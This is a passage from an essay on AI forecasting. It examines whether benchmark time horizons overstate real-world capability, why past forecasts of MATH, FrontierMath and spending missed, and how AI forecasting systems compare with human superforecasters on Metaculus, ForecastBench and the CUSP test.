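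Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes benchmark-based measurements of AI time horizons. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. For the same AI models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

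Naam's largest ratio depends partly on how he estimates the benchmark figure. He gives the best AI model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes, as implied by that ratio. But he derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's own November figure of up to 27 hours was for a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier AI models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same is true here, METR's figure would correspond to an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours, which would still be 22 to 34 times the internal estimate.

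A constant gap would push back the forecast dates for real work without changing the rate of progress. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and the result also depends on which tasks employees give to AI. If 10% of those tasks were impossible, an AI model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

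Naam's argument limits what readers can infer about real work from a forecast of METR's published figure, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. It also affects the comparison between fast and slow forecasters, because someone who expected slow progress at messy tasks may have been right about those tasks while badly underestimating benchmark scores.

### Where the errors came from

No study has separated the errors caused by missed breakthroughs from those with other causes. The 2021 MATH forecasts are one of the clearest cases of a missed change in method. The benchmark's creators had warned that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50%, combined a large language model with extra training on mathematical text and prompts that made it reason step by step. Researchers popularized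 such prompts only in early 2022, after the contest's forecasts.

Todd attributes his own errors mostly to other causes. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to the older one, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Over 18 months, the time horizon would double 2.6 times if it doubled every seven months and 4.5 times if it doubled every four. A forecast halfway between them would be too low by nearly a factor of two if the faster trend continued. His mistake was to treat the effect of a breakthrough that had already happened as partly temporary. The LEAP experts made a larger version of this mistake in 2026, when they forecast a year-end time horizon that fitted the old doubling time.

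Todd also misread the scale. On a logarithmic curve, he explains, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score, is a better scale for the whole range. The next table extends FrontierMath's progress during 2025 for another nine months, using either percentage points or log-odds and starting from the score before or after o3.

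| Score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for September 2026, percentage points | Forecast for September 2026, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Only the forecast that used log-odds and counted o3's jump as part of the trend came close. A forecaster at the end of 2025 therefore needed to expect gains as large as those from the last breakthrough to continue, but did not need to foresee another breakthrough. Each trend line uses only two data points, and choosing between the lines is easy in hindsight.

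Thinking about S-shaped curves did not always make forecasts more accurate. Some respondents noted that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, and forecast a score of almost 90% on SWE-bench Verified, but the top score reached only 81%. Epoch AI found that the AI models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so flawed questions probably weren't the main obstacle. It suspects chance may have played a part.

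Todd gives a different reason for his 7% on unsolved mathematics. He had not expected FrontierMath to saturate so soon, and he had thought that solving problems with known answers was much further from finding new ideas than it turned out to be. Even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would not have corrected the second assumption. New methods may also have mattered, since OpenAI used an unreleased model that was much better at mathematics than its current model. But OpenAI also ran as many as 10,000 copies at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the result came from a new method rather than from more spending.

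Forecasters can also underestimate spending. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that this was far too low and predicted a billion-dollar run by 2025. A forecast that includes every relevant method can still miss a large rise in capability if it underestimates spending.

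### AI systems as forecasters

If people keep making the same mistakes about AI, AI systems might forecast it better. Metaculus ran a tournament with questions about early 2026, on subjects from politics and economics to AI. On 99 questions, it compared the combined forecasts of the ten best of 173 automated forecasters, or bots, with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The difference is too small to show which team was better.

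The improvement was large. Metaculus reports that the bots had earlier trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in early 2025 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. But these figures don't form a steady trend, and each comparison used different questions. In 2026, nine of the ten professionals still scored better than every bot.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison, gave a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would have done on later questions. Also in July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters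 Are Here* put the best AI systems slightly behind top professionals and predicted that the systems would catch up in about six months.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many ForecastBench questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, unlike the new situations that its clients ask about. It also raises the concern that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of an earlier AI model, GPT-4.5. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but copying would matter for forecasts of AI progress in particular, because a system that repeats the market price can't correct a market that has overlooked a breakthrough.

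Tests on scientific advances have given worse results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six AI models whether an advance would happen, which method would produce it, how to achieve it, and when it would become public. The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right method from four options 79% of the time. All six models were right 45% to 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen. Answering "no" to every such question would have been right 57% of the time.

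The yes-or-no questions are an imperfect test of foresight. Wu and colleagues created the questions with the answer "no" by altering details of real results. In one pair about drugs that act on the same opioid receptor, GPT-5.4 got both questions wrong because it expected the altered result instead of the real one. Forecasters of AI progress rarely need to make such fine distinctions. The models also did about as well on results from after their training data ended as on earlier ones, so not knowing the future can't fully explain their poor scores.

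All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 5 months for Llama 3.3, 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o. This resembles the human error on AI benchmarks, but the choice of questions contributes to it. CUSP asks for dates only for advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose a model correctly believes that each of many advances is equally likely to appear at any time from 2025 through 2029, and predicts mid-2027 for all of them. If researchers test it only on the advances that appeared in 2025, its predictions will be two years late on average, even though its beliefs were calibrated. Wu and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident, which the choice of questions doesn't explain.

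AI forecasters may share people's caution about breakthroughs because people instruct them to be cautious. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions, as the success of the no-change algorithm in the 2022 tournament suggests, but it lowers the probability that forecasters give to any event without a precedent. People and AI systems both gave a 5% chance to a Millennium Prize solution in 2026, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the estimate.
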